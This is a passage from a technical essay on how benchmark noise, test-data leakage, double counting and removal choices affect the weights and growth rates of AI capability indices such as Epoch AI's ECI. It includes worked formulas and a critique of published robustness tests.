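Doubling a benchmark's noise, σ_b, cuts its information to a quarter because σ_b is squared in the denominator. If a model has five equally informative scores, each has a weight of 20%. Doubling the noise of one reduces its weight to 0.25/4.25, or 5.9%. Saturation also reduces information, because μ(1 − μ) shrinks as scores approach 100%.

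| Expected score | Information with original noise | Information with doubled noise |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 25% |
| 80% | 64% | 16% |
| 90% | 36% | 9% |
| 95% | 19% | 5% |

The slope also has a large effect. ARC-AGI's slope is 0.21 and WeirdML's is 0.08, so with equal noise and scores near 50%, ARC-AGI would count for almost seven times as much as WeirdML.

Epoch AI's assumption that noise shrinks near 100% matters for saturated benchmarks. The post *a benchmark is a sensor* assumes constant noise instead. It estimates that a score of 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4 implies an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, and that a score of 95% implies 176 ± 4. Under Epoch AI's assumption, the margin at 95% would be only about 1.7. In Epoch AI's fit, a benchmark at 95% therefore keeps 19% of the information it provides at 50%, compared with less than 4% under constant noise. Epoch AI's assumption is probably more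 realistic, since the post acknowledges that scores tend to vary less at the extremes.

It also means that saturation gives less protection against leakage than the table suggests. If leakage adds δ to a score, the capability that the score implies rises by δ / [α_bμ(1 − μ)]. Multiplying this by the benchmark's weight gives

shift in capability estimate ≈ α_bδ / (4σ_b² × total information)

The factor μ(1 − μ) cancels out because a saturated benchmark has less weight but each extra point on it implies a larger gain in capability. Inflating a score by two points therefore shifts the estimate about as much at 95% as at 50%, if the total information is the same.

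These formulas become unreliable very close to 100%, where small choices in data preparation can change the result. The beta distribution in Epoch AI's fit can't produce a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI enters a perfect score as 99.9%. Entering 99.99% instead would raise the implied capability by 29 ECI points on a benchmark with WeirdML's slope, although a model's other scores would reduce the effect. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, reported that this choice affects the index.

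### Leakage that doesn't look like noise

Epoch AI's fit uses only benchmark scores, so a leak reduces a benchmark's weight only if it makes the scores more scattered. Whether it does so depends on which models benefit.

| Who benefits from the leak | How it appears in the fit | Effect on the benchmark's weight |
|---|---|---|
| All models, by the same number of logits | The benchmark looks easier | Little or none |
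| More capable models benefit more | The slope looks steeper | Rises |
| Some developers' models | The scores look noisier | Falls |

Suppose a benchmark has a noise level of 5 points and a leak adds 8 points to the scores of a quarter of the models. The leak adds 8² × 0.25 × 0.75 = 12 to the variance, which rises from 25 to 37, so the benchmark loses about a third of its information. If the leak helps half the models, the loss is 39%. If it helps all of them, there is almost no loss, so the statistical weighting is least sensitive to a leak that has reached every developer.

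A leak that favours capable models can even increase a benchmark's weight. If the leak raises the estimated slope from 0.08 to 0.10, the benchmark's information rises by 56%, because information depends on the square of the slope.

Even when the fit detects extra noise, it assigns that noise to the whole benchmark. This discounts the accurate scores of models that weren't trained on the questions and only partly removes the advantage of those that were. An index builder who knew which models had been trained on the questions could assign the extra noise to those models' scores alone, but identifying them would require evidence from outside the score table.

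The fit also gives an unusually noisy new benchmark nearly the same noise level as the others until it has more than a handful of scores. This happens because the fit starts with an assumed typical noise level of around 10 points, revises it using all the benchmarks together, and pulls each benchmark's estimate towards it.

Wrong answer keys can reduce a benchmark's weight by making its curve look flatter. If the slope falls from 0.08 to 0.06, the benchmark contributes 44% less information. But its weight falls only once there are enough strong models to reveal the ceiling on scores, and by then the benchmark may already have distorted the recent trend.

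### When a poor fit reflects a real skill

Scores can also scatter because models are good at different things. Ho and colleagues found that some Claude models beat their predictions on coding tasks and some Gemini models did so on image tasks. They also found that Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, as did several Claude models on GeoBench. They see this pattern as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on coding and Google DeepMind more on tasks with images.

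The coding pattern has persisted. In a May 2026 analysis listed on Epoch AI's page for Alexander Barry, its head of capabilities tracking, most generations of Claude did better on software engineering than their general ECI would suggest and worse on mathematics, though the mathematics gap may be narrowing. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 had a general ECI of 164 and a software engineering score of 167. GPT-6 Astra had a general ECI of 166, but scored 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering.

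A difference of 3 ECI points corresponds to about 6 percentage points on a benchmark with a slope of 0.08 and scores near 50%, which is almost as large as the 8-point leak in the earlier example. An index with a single capability number can't distinguish a leak from a real advantage in coding, so it treats the advantage as noise in the coding benchmarks. Reducing those benchmarks' weight for this reason would lower Claude models' index scores and could change which model holds the record.

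Comparing scores across benchmarks can help distinguish real skill from a leak. Real coding skill should raise scores on several coding tests, including private ones, while a leak should mostly affect the test that leaked. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 46% on FrontierCode 2.0, a private benchmark, and the next models score 42%. This is consistent with real skill, but the lead is only about five of the 132 tasks.

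Another approach is to estimate more than one capability per model. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Burnham (2025) in which two components explained most of the variation in benchmark scores. One was general capability, and the other was strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics, a pattern typical of Claude models. A fit with a separate coding dimension would no longer treat this pattern as noise. But it would need more scores per model, and it would produce a single growth rate only if the builder decided how to combine the dimensions.

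### Counting the same evidence twice

A benchmark's weight can change by accident, as in the earlier example of a benchmark split into two. If a model has five equally informative scores and one of those benchmarks enters the fit as two, the weight of the original questions can rise from 20% to 33%. The reported uncertainty also shrinks by about 9%, though nobody has collected new evidence.

Ho and colleagues described this problem for their least-squares fit. Giving each benchmark its own noise level solves only part of it. Splitting a 500-question benchmark in half makes each half noisier because its average covers fewer questions. At a score of 50%, the sampling error rises from 2.2 to 3.2 points. If sampling error were the only noise, each half would carry half the original information and the total weight would stay the same. But part of the noise usually comes from specialisation or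 from tuning towards the benchmark, which affects both halves alike. If the original benchmark had a total noise level of 5 points, the two halves together would carry 1.67 times its information.

Epoch AI's list includes pairs of related benchmarks, such as ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0, and CL-bench and CL-bench Life. If a developer tunes a model towards one benchmark in a pair, the model may gain on both, and the fit will treat the two gains as independent evidence, as it would if a single benchmark were split in two.

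The overlap matters less when the newer version is much harder. If a model scores 95% on the old version and 50% on the new one, most of the information about its ability comes from the new one. If the two versions have equal slopes and noise levels, the pair counts for about 1.19 times as much as the new version alone. Removing the old version would therefore change little for current models, but it would remove a useful score for models from a few years ago.

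Correlations between benchmarks don't directly measure double counting. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, but much of this arises because better models do better on most tests, which is what the index is supposed to capture. The relevant figure is the correlation ρ that remains between two benchmarks' errors after the fit has accounted for general capability. If n benchmarks have equal noise and their errors are all correlated by ρ, they are worth

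n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent benchmarks. For example, three coding tests with ρ = 0.8 are worth only 1.15, although a fit that assumes independence counts them as three. A builder can correct for this by dividing each one's information by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, which is 2.6 here.

Weighting benchmarks by how well they correlate with the index would be a mistake, because it would give duplicates even more weight. A benchmark with several near-copies in the index will correlate well with it partly because the copies helped determine the result. Epoch AI found such correlations ranging from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90.

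Fixed category weights prevent some double counting in a weighted average. Artificial Analysis gives coding 25%, so adding another coding test would reduce the weight of the existing ones. But tests in different categories can still overlap. Terminal-Bench 4.0 is in the coding category and Terminal-Bench-Science is in the science category, but both use public tasks at a command line. Together they make up 25% of the index, and a model tuned to that format could score higher on both.

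### Partial weight or deletion

Reducing a benchmark's weight keeps some of its information but also some of its bias. In the earlier example, a leaked benchmark with a tenth of the weight added 0.4 points a year to the index. If the builder halves its weight and rescales the others so that all the weights add up to 1, the benchmark still adds 0.21 points a year, whereas deleting it removes all of the bias.

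Deletion also makes the estimate less precise, so the better choice depends on the size of the bias. Let V be the variance of a capability estimate based only on clean benchmarks, U the variance of the estimate from the suspect one, and B the bias that leakage adds to the suspect estimate. If the suspect benchmark has weight w, the expected squared error of the combined estimate is

(1 − w)²V + w²(U + B²)

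which is smallest when

w = V / (V + U + B²)

Suppose a model scores near 50% on five benchmarks, one of them suspect, and each benchmark has a slope of 0.08 and a noise level of 5 percentage points. Each score alone gives an estimate of the model's capability with a standard error of 2.5 ECI points. Each percentage point of inflation in the suspect score adds half an ECI point of bias to its estimate.

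| Treatment of the suspect benchmark | Typical error with 2 points of inflation | Typical error with 8 points of inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Full weight (20%) | 1.14 ECI points | 1.37 ECI points |
| Best partial weight | 1.13 (weight 18%) | 1.21 (weight 7%) |
| Deletion | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Deleting the benchmark is better than keeping it at full weight only when inflation exceeds about 5.6 points. With 2 points of inflation, deletion does more harm than good. With 8 points, deletion is clearly better than full weight, and the best partial weight improves on deletion by only 3%. Partial weight is thus a modest improvement on the right choice between keeping and deleting, and is mostly useful when that choice might be wrong.

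The break-even point for deleting a benchmark is different when the index is used to estimate a growth rate. Random errors partly cancel out when a line is fitted to a dozen models' scores, but inflation that rises steadily with release date does not, so deletion becomes worthwhile at a lower level of inflation. If the inflation is constant and the index is a weighted average, there may be no reason to remove the benchmark from a growth estimate.

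If a builder knows how much a score is inflated, subtracting that amount is better than only reducing the benchmark's weight. In the same example, suppose an audit finds that leakage added 6 points to a score, with a standard error of 2. After subtracting the 6 points, the builder only needs to allow for the remaining uncertainty, and the best weight is still 18%. Reducing the weight alone would treat leakage as equally likely to raise or lower scores, when it nearly always raises them.

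Partial weights also avoid a sudden change at a threshold. Under a rule that drops any benchmark with more than 10% flawed items, a benchmark with an estimated 9.9% keeps its full weight and one with 10.1% is removed, even though a typical audit can't distinguish the two. Suppose scores on one of ten equally weighted benchmarks rise by 20 points a year and scores on the others by 8. The index rises by 9.2 points a year with that benchmark and 8.0 without it, so a single disputed item could change index growth by 1.2 points a year. A sliding rule could give full weight up to 5% flawed items and reduce it steadily to zero at 15%. Around 10%, a change of one percentage point in the estimated flaw rate would then change index growth by only about 0.1 points a year.

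The index builder has to justify the two limits of such a rule, and an audit doesn't supply them. In October 2026 *The Epoch Brief* announced reviews that graded one benchmark as Verified and three as Flawed, and found too little information to grade four others. A grade of Flawed doesn't directly determine whether a benchmark should get half weight or a quarter.

A chosen weight is easy to apply in a latent-scale fit. Ho and colleagues note that users can give more weight to benchmarks they consider reliable. In a Bayesian fit, a builder can multiply a benchmark's log-likelihood, which measures how well the fit explains its scores, by a number between 0 and 1. Multiplying by one quarter has about the same effect as doubling σ_b. Starting the fit with a higher expected σ_b would be less reliable, because many consistent but inflated scores could pull the estimate back down.

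A builder could set each benchmark's weight by how well it predicts something outside the index. Ho and colleagues tested how well individual benchmarks predicted METR's time horizons. The median R² was 0.62 across the 18 benchmarks with enough data. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², meaning it predicted worse than a simple average. FrontierMath had an R² of 0.97, but based on only about ten models. A builder who used this method in 2025 would have given FrontierMath a high weight, well before Epoch AI found how many of its problems were faulty.

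## Recomputing growth after benchmarks are removed

An analyst can measure how much a disputed benchmark affects a growth estimate by computing growth with and without it. This takes one short formula for a weighted average, but it is harder for a latent scale because removing a benchmark can also change the units of growth.

### Weighted averages

For a fixed set of models, the slope of a weighted average is the weighted average of the benchmarks' own slopes. If g_b is the growth rate of benchmark b in points a year, the index grows by S = Σ w_b × g_b. When the builder drops b, the other weights add up to 1 − w_b, so the builder divides each of them by 1 − w_b. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to building country rankings written jointly with the European Commission, rescales weights in the same way when it leaves out an indicator. The new slope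 is

S′ = (S − w_b g_b) / (1 − w_b)

and subtracting S gives

change in slope = w_b(S − g_b) / (1 − w_b)

Growth falls if the removed benchmark was rising faster than the index and rises if it was slower. With ten equally weighted benchmarks and an index that grows by 12 points a year, the formula gives:

| Growth of the removed benchmark | Index growth without it | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 25 points a year | 10.6 | −12% |
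| 12 points a year | 12.0 | 0% |
| 2 points a year | 13.1 | +9% |

Neither of these changes is evidence of a flaw in the benchmark. A benchmark that rises by 25 points a year may have leaked, or it may test a skill that models are learning quickly. One that rises by 2 points a year may have wrong answer keys, or it may be saturated.

The same formula works for removing a group of benchmarks, with the group's total weight and weighted average slope as inputs. Dropping both the fast and the slow benchmark from this index lowers growth only from 12 to 11.6 because their effects mostly cancel.

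The formula also assumes that all the remaining benchmarks share the freed weight. Artificial Analysis gives coding a fixed 25% of its index, with 15% for FrontierCode 2.0 and 10% for Terminal-Bench 4.0. If it dropped FrontierCode and spread the weight over the whole index, Terminal-Bench would rise to 11.8%. If coding kept its 25%, Terminal-Bench would get all of it. In that case

change in slope = w_b(g_c − g_b)

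where g_c is the average slope of the remaining benchmarks in the category. Suppose the index grows by 12 points a year, FrontierCode by 25 and Terminal-Bench by 30. Dropping FrontierCode then lowers index growth by 2.3 points a year under the first rule and raises it by 0.75 under the second. An analyst therefore has to state where the weight goes.

The calculation has to start from benchmark scores, because published index values aren't comparable across versions. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compared the same models' scores before and after changes to the Artificial Analysis index and found median ratios between 0.56 and 0.88. At those ratios, an unchanged model that had scored 60 would drop to between 34 and 53.

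### Units on a latent scale

A latent scale has no weights to rescale, so the analyst has to refit the whole statistical model. Epoch AI warns that values can shift even for AI models whose own data haven't changed, because the fit estimates everything jointly. The fits with and without the benchmark should therefore use the same snapshot of scores, so that they differ only in the removed benchmark.

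The units can differ between the two fits because the logistic equation depends only on α_b(C_m − D_b). Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves all predicted scores unchanged. So does dividing every capability and difficulty by some number k and multiplying every slope by k. All of these scales fit the data equally well, so the builder has to choose one.

Epoch AI makes this choice in two steps. It first fits a raw scale on which the benchmarks' difficulties add up to zero and their slopes have a geometric mean of 1. Removing a benchmark changes the set to which these conditions apply. Suppose an analyst removes one of 41 benchmarks, and its slope is 2.6 times the geometric mean. The other slopes must rise by 2.4% to bring their mean back to 1, and all capability gaps shrink by 2.4%. Growth on the raw scale would look slower even if the removed benchmark agreed perfectly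 with the others.

Epoch AI then converts the raw values so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150:

ECI_m = 130 + 20 × (C_m − C_Sonnet) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet)

This removes the accidental change of units, but it also determines part of the measured growth in advance. The two anchor models are set 20 points apart and came out 413 days apart, so the ECI will always show average growth of 17.7 points a year between them, whichever benchmarks go into the fit. Epoch AI's separate mathematics index has the same two anchors, so it shows the same 20-point gain, even if models improved much more in mathematics than in general over that period.

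Suppose a clean benchmark that stays in the index sets the unit of the raw scale. GPT-5 is 0.84 units above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a model released a year after GPT-5 is another 0.56 units higher. The table shows how the last year's growth depends on the way removing a suspect benchmark changes these gaps.

| Effect of the removal | Sonnet to GPT-5 | GPT-5 to later model | ECI growth in the last year |
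|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.56 | 13.3 |
| Both gaps shrink by 10% | 0.756 | 0.504 | 13.3 |
| Only GPT-5 falls | 0.756 | 0.644 | 17.0 |
| Only the later model falls | 0.84 | 0.504 | 12.0 |

ECI measures growth relative to the gap between the anchors. If the benchmark had inflated progress evenly throughout, removing it would not change the ECI growth rate. If it had inflated only GPT-5's score, removing it would make later growth look 28% faster, although the later model's capability is unchanged.

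A unit-free alternative is to divide a later slope by an earlier one from the same fit. Epoch AI's trends of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning models give a ratio of 2.3, which would stay the same if Epoch AI rescaled the index by setting GPT-5 at 200. Anthropic used such a ratio for its own version of the index in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3 depending on the date at which Anthropic split the trend, so an analyst should use the same date for the fits with and without the removed benchmarks.

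Like the ECI growth rate, a ratio can't reveal inflation that was equally fast in both periods. To detect it, the analyst needs a unit defined by benchmarks rather than models. One way is to set the average slope of a core group of clean benchmarks to 1 in both fits, so that growth is measured in logits per year on those benchmarks. The result depends on the core group being clean, so the analyst should audit that group first.

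### Removing an anchor or a link

Ho and colleagues anchor their scale to the WinoGrande benchmark by fixing its slope at 1, which sets the unit for their growth estimate of 0.55 units a year. An analyst who removes WinoGrande needs another anchor, and has to refit the full data with that anchor too so that both growth rates are in the same unit. Suppose the new anchor had a slope of 1.6 on the old scale. Setting its slope to 1 multiplies every capability by 1.6, so the same growth becomes 0.88 units a year. Comparing 0.88 with the published 0.55 would make progress look 60% faster without WinoGrande, even though only the unit had changed.

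Ho and colleagues faced a related problem when they compared benchmarks that developers report with those that developers don't. The fits for the two groups needed a common anchor, but no benchmark belonged to both. They used about 20 benchmarks as the anchor in turn, adding each one to both groups, and averaged the results. Changing the anchor in their main fit changed the estimated capabilities very little.

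A faulty anchor benchmark can affect far more than its own scores. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which adjusts the price of AI services for quality, first fits its capability scale to ten anchor benchmarks alone. Its audit therefore tests those ten first, and its leakage check refits the scale on a new set of anchors. If removing benchmarks left Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an anchor model for the ECI, with too few scores to qualify for the index, Epoch AI would also need a different anchor model.

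Removing the main benchmark linking old and new models causes a more serious problem. If only one benchmark was run on both groups, the data would no longer determine growth from old to new once it was removed. The fit could move all the new models and their benchmarks up by 10 points, or stretch the gaps between them, and still match the scores equally well.

The software may still return a growth rate even if nothing links the groups. The least-squares fit by Ho and colleagues penalizes large parameter values, and that penalty would then help determine the distance between the groups. In a Bayesian fit, the priors would do the same, although very wide intervals should at least make the problem visible.

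One model tested on benchmarks from both groups is enough to align the groups' positions but not their units. Aligning the units takes two shared models of different capability, or one shared benchmark on which both groups' models have well-spread scores. The linking scores must also be far enough from 0% and 100% to be informative. For example, GPT-4o mini links GSM8K, where it scored 91%, to OTIS Mock AIME, where it scored 7%. Under Epoch AI's noise assumption, these scores carry only 33% and 26% as much information as a score of 50% would.

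Anthropic reports that only a small number of shared models and tests connect its internal results with Epoch AI's public ones. Removing a few of those shared tests could change how Anthropic's models compare with other developers' models much more than it changes the trend among Anthropic's own.

If a suspect benchmark is important for linking old models to newer ones, the analyst can sometimes retire it instead of deleting it. Otherwise, someone has to run old models on newer benchmarks for the result of removing it to be meaningful.

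### Tests from one benchmark to many

#### Leaving out one benchmark at a time

The simplest test is to remove each benchmark in turn, refit the index and record the percentage change in growth. With 41 benchmarks, this requires 41 refits, which finish within minutes because a least-squares fit like the one by Ho and colleagues takes several seconds at most. The test should include the benchmarks nobody suspects, because a 3% change means little until the analyst knows whether removing a sound benchmark changes growth by a similar amount.

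Removing one benchmark at a time can miss a flaw that several benchmarks share. Suppose a model's capability estimate is the average of the values implied by five benchmarks, and leakage raises two of those values by 4 ECI points each. The estimate is then 1.6 points too high. Removing either leaked benchmark lowers it by only 0.6 points, because the other still raises it. Removing both lowers it by the full 1.6.

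#### Leaving out the suspect group

The analyst should also remove all the benchmarks that meet the exclusion rule together, and do the same for benchmarks that share a source or format. Anthropic ran such tests on whole families of benchmarks, and separately removed groups of models.

Removing the suspect benchmarks as a group shows their combined effect on growth, but not its cause. If they are mostly coding tests, growth might fall because leaked test data no longer inflates the scores, or because models were improving unusually fast at coding. Replacing the suspect tests with clean coding benchmarks would help distinguish these explanations.

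#### Removing random groups

Removing any six benchmarks will change the growth rate somewhat. To judge whether removing six suspect benchmarks has an unusually large effect, the analyst can remove many random groups of six and compare the changes. Suppose removing the suspect group lowers the growth rate by 8%, and removing 4 of 99 random groups lowers it by at least as much. Counting the suspect group itself, 5 of 100 groups have an effect that large, which gives a p-value of 0.05.

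Ho and colleagues compared reported and unreported benchmarks. To see how large a difference arises by chance, they randomly split the other benchmarks into two equal sets 100 times for each anchor.

The random groups should match the suspect group in size, categories and periods, and have similar numbers of scores. Suspect benchmarks are often old and popular, with scores from many models, so removing them takes away more data than removing the same number of obscure ones. Matching the groups makes the comparison fairer, but an index with only three coding benchmarks may not have enough suitable groups.

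Removing benchmarks at random also gives a rough measure of how much growth depends on the choice of benchmarks. Anthropic, which named benchmark selection as its greatest uncertainty, drew its error bars from 100 refits, each using a random 80% of the benchmarks. Error bars made this way tend to understate how much the result would change with a wholly different selection, because any two subsets share most of their benchmarks. For a plain average of randomly chosen benchmarks, the spread between 80% subsets is only half the standard error. Subsets of 50% would give about the right spread.

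#### Searching for the most influential set

Another approach is to look for the few benchmarks whose removal changes growth the most, whether or not anyone suspects them. An index with 41 benchmarks has 11,521 possible sets of one, two or three benchmarks. At five seconds per fit, a computer could try them all in 16 hours. Trying every set of five would take another 43 days.

Searching through individual scores this way is hopeless. The data of Ho and colleagues contain 1,324 scores, which give more than 30 trillion sets of five. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, developed a shortcut for this problem:

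1. Give every data point a weight of 1 and calculate how fast the result changes as each weight starts to fall.
2. Sort the data points by this rate and select those that push the result furthest in the chosen direction.
3. Remove the selected points and run the analysis once more.

The last step matters because the rates in the first step only approximate the effect of a complete removal. In a weighted average, the approximate change from removing b is w_b(S − g_b), and the exact formula divides this by 1 − w_b. For the benchmark that grows by 25 points a year, the approximation gives −1.3 points instead of −1.44. The new fit gives the exact effect of removing the selected points. Removing some other set might have a larger effect, so the result is a lower bound on the worst case.

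Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, applied the method to Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of AI answers. They found that removing a particular 0.003% of the votes changed the top-ranked model. They confirmed each change they found by refitting the rankings without those votes, but note that the search can miss others.

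The shortcut also assumes that the growth rate changes smoothly with the weights, but the rate can jump if a small change in weights removes a model from the frontier of record-setting models. The analyst should select the frontier again in the final refit and, for small sets of benchmarks, try all combinations instead of using the shortcut.

Data can have a large effect in this test and still be correct. Broderick and colleagues found that removing one of about 16,500 households from a study of small loans in Mexico changed the sign of the estimated average effect on profits. They show that such sensitivity can arise in a correct analysis without gross outliers, and that ordinary standard errors don't reveal it. If growth barely changes even in the worst case, a dispute over a few benchmarks hardly matters. A large change identifies the removed benchmarks as the next ones to audit.

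#### Changing the weights

An analyst can also reduce a suspect benchmark's weight in steps rather than remove it at once. In the ten-benchmark example, halving the weight of the benchmark that grows by 25 points a year lowers index growth from 12 to 11.3, and removing it lowers growth to 10.6. On a latent scale, the analyst can multiply the benchmark's contribution to the fit by 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. If growth changes steadily across the steps, the exact weight matters little. A sudden jump between two steps often means a different model has become a record-holder or a link has become too weak.

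The OECD handbook goes further and varies several choices at once, using the Technology Achievement Index, which ranks countries on eight indicators. Each simulation randomly leaves out one indicator or none, and randomly selects how to scale the data, which method to use for setting weights, which expert's weights to use, and how to combine the indicators. The handbook then calculates how much each choice contributes to the variation in countries' ranks. Leaving out an indicator accounted for 15% of the variation by itself, and 44% when its interactions with the other choices were included. With the method of combining indicators fixed, the total including interactions fell to 21%. Removing indicators from only one version of the index would not have shown these interactions.

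For an AI index, the other choices would include the start date, the shape of the trend line and the definition of the frontier. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used four ways of preparing the data:

- models that set a record at release
- the main numbered releases from three large developers
- the best score available on each day
- daily values on straight lines drawn between successive records

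An analyst could repeat every benchmark removal with each of them. COINr, a software package for building composite indicators, automates this by storing every choice behind an index and rebuilding the index with any choice changed. The handbook's method needs n(k + 2) runs for k choices, where n is usually in the hundreds or thousands. Five choices with n at 500 would take 3,500 fits, or about five hours at five seconds per fit. Epoch AI's Bayesian fit would probably take much longer.

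Anthropic also refitted its index at each past release, using only the data available at the time, to check whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it came out. This test is useful for benchmarks too, because a new model's estimate may depend on a few scores that later results will outweigh.

### What to report

The report should give growth with and without the suspect benchmarks on the same scale, and the percentage change between the two. For a latent scale, it should also state the anchors and give a ratio of slopes.

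The growth rates with and without the benchmark need a confidence interval for their difference as well as one each. The two estimates share nearly all their data, so their errors are strongly correlated, and the difference can be statistically significant even when the separate intervals overlap. Suppose growth is 12.0 points a year with the benchmark and 10.6 without it, each with a standard error of 1 point. The 95% intervals, 10.0 to 14.0 and 8.6 to 12.6, overlap heavily. But if the errors have a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of the difference is √(1 + 1 − 2 × 0.95), or 0.32. The 95% interval for the 1.4-point difference is then about 0.8 to 2.0, which excludes zero.

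To calculate an interval for the difference in growth rates, the analyst can create many slightly different versions of the score table, by resampling each benchmark's questions or by adding random errors of a realistic size. For each version, the analyst calculates growth with and without the suspect benchmark and records the difference. Fitting the two indices separately and comparing random draws from each would treat their errors as independent and make the interval much too wide.

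Readers also need to know which models joined or left the frontier, since the gaps between record-holders can be tiny. In Epoch AI's September data, o3-pro is 0.45 points above o3, and GPT-5 Pro is 0.29 points above GPT-5. A straight line fitted to the 13 reasoning models on that frontier rises by 14.2 points a year. If removing a benchmark left o1 with too few scores to qualify, a line through the other 12 models would rise by 14.6 points a year. But without o1, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet would each have set a record in early 2025, and a line that includes them rises by nearly 15.3 points a year. Growth would be about 1.1 points a year higher even if every remaining model kept the same score. Reporting growth for both a fixed list of models and a newly selected frontier shows how much of a change comes from such replacements.

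The report should list the models that no longer have enough scores after the removal, state how many models with informative scores still connect the older benchmarks to the newer ones, and show how much wider the early models' uncertainty intervals have become. If few connecting models remain, a large change in estimated growth may come from the weaker link between old and new benchmarks rather than from the flaw that prompted the removal.

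## What published tests found when benchmarks were removed

Few researchers have published growth rates with benchmarks removed, and most of the results come from Ho and colleagues. Their growth estimate changed little when they removed benchmarks at random. Nobody appears to have published the more relevant test, which would compare growth with and without the leaked or faulty benchmarks.

### Random removal

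Ho and colleagues ran 100 trials, each time leaving out a random subset of their 38 benchmarks, refitting the scale and recomputing the frontier growth rate. The median was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as the 0.55 with all the benchmarks. The middle 95% of results ran from 0.43 to 0.64.

Under the paper's fitted relation between capability and METR's time horizon, growth of 0.43 units a year, the low end of that range, multiplies the horizon by 4.9 each year. Growth of 0.64 units, the high end, multiplies it by 10.6.

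The close match between 0.54 and 0.55 provides almost no evidence about leakage. Suppose leakage raised the growth implied by half of the benchmarks by 0.2 units a year. The full index would overstate growth by about 0.1, and so would a typical random selection, because about half of its benchmarks would have leaked too. The median would match the original estimate however severe the leakage was. Benchmarks also tend to rank models similarly, so removing a few at random usually changes little.

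The spread of the results is more informative, but Ho and colleagues don't state what share of the benchmarks each selection left out. Removing only a few benchmarks leaves most of the data unchanged, so the results cluster tightly. If growth behaved like a plain average over benchmarks, leaving out a share d would produce a spread of √(d/(1 − d)) times the standard error due to the choice of benchmarks. Dividing the published range by that factor gives a rough estimate of how much growth might vary with an entirely new set of similar benchmarks.

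| Share left out each time | Implied 95% range for a new set of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.22 to 0.85 units a year |
| 20% | 0.33 to 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.43 to 0.64 |

They also don't say what they did when a selection left out WinoGrande, the benchmark that sets the unit of their scale. If they used another benchmark to set the unit, part of the spread comes from that change.

Random removal rarely takes out all the suspect benchmarks together. The data include at least five with known problems: SWE-bench Verified, FrontierMath, MMLU, GSM8K and MATH Level 5. Removing 8 of the 38 benchmarks at random would take out all five about once in 9,000 tries, and removing 19 would do so about twice in 100.

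The random results would still be useful for judging a targeted test. The effect of removing a suspect group of the same size would stand out from that of random removals only if growth fell below 0.43 (a 22% drop) or rose above 0.64 (a 16% increase).

### Benchmarks that developers report

The second test by Ho and colleagues addresses inflated scores more directly. They counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek, had published a score on it. They estimated the 0.12-unit advantage on reported benchmarks by fitting nine reported benchmarks and ten unreported ones separately, with a shared anchor.

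The paper equates 0.12 units with a sixth of a year of progress. At the paper's main growth rate of 0.55 units a year, 0.12 units would be 0.22 of a year, or about 11 weeks. Rounding doesn't explain the discrepancy, because even 0.115 units would give 0.21. The most likely explanation is that the researchers used their faster rate for the period since April 2024, 0.69 units a year, which gives 0.17, or about a sixth. That rate would suit the test, which uses only benchmarks from 2024 onwards, but the paper doesn't mention using it. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), 0.12 units is roughly 3 points.

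#### Whether chance explains the difference

Tested against random splits of the benchmarks, the difference had p-values from 0.1 to 0.37 across the anchors, averaging 0.22. The paper mentions 19 benchmarks but 20 anchors, which hardly matters for the average. The p-values all come from nearly the same data, so they aren't 20 independent tests.

A p-value of 0.22 means that chance could easily have produced the difference, not that the true difference is zero. If the test was two-sided and the random differences were roughly normal, the standard error was about 0.10 units. The 95% interval for the true difference would then run from about −0.07 to 0.31 units, with the upper end equal to more than half a year of progress. The observed difference needed to be about 0.19 units, or four months of progress, to reach significance. With so few benchmarks, the test could have missed inflation that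 matters.

#### What the two groups contain

A published score is weak evidence that a benchmark leaked into training data. The paper's labels and release dates imply that the nine reported benchmarks are Aider Polyglot, Cybench, FrontierMath, LiveBench, OSWorld, OTIS Mock AIME, SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench and VideoMME. FrontierMath's problems were mostly private, and LiveBench's designers set out to limit leakage. But an unreported benchmark may have been on the public web for months before a developer collected training data.

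The two groups also test different skills. The reported group has many coding and mathematics benchmarks, while the unreported benchmarks came from a pool that includes computer games, story writing and computer-aided design. Developers work hard on coding and mathematics because customers want them, so models could do better on the reported group without having seen any of the test questions.

Unreported benchmarks tend to be newer and harder, so the date limit made the groups more alike by excluding everything before 2024. But it also excluded GSM8K, MMLU and MATH Level 5, which are among the benchmarks there is most reason to suspect.

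#### Inflation that cancels out

The design also cannot detect any inflation that follows a regular pattern, such as leakage that would add the same number of logits to every model's score on every reported benchmark. Both fits measure capability from the same anchor and can adjust the difficulty of every other benchmark.

- If the anchor is an unreported benchmark, the reported ones simply come out as easier, and the capabilities stay where they were.
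- If the anchor is a reported benchmark, its inflated scores raise the capabilities by the same amount in both fits.

Either way, the difference between the fits is about zero. Inflation that grows steadily with capability also cancels, because the slopes absorb it. The 0.12 units can therefore reflect only leakage that affects models unevenly, differences in skills, and chance. Leakage common to all models could be much larger.

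Ho and colleagues didn't publish a growth rate for either group, but anyone could compute both with their public code. These rates would be more useful than the 0.12 units for judging whether measured progress is too fast, although the two groups still test different skills.

### The effect of the start date

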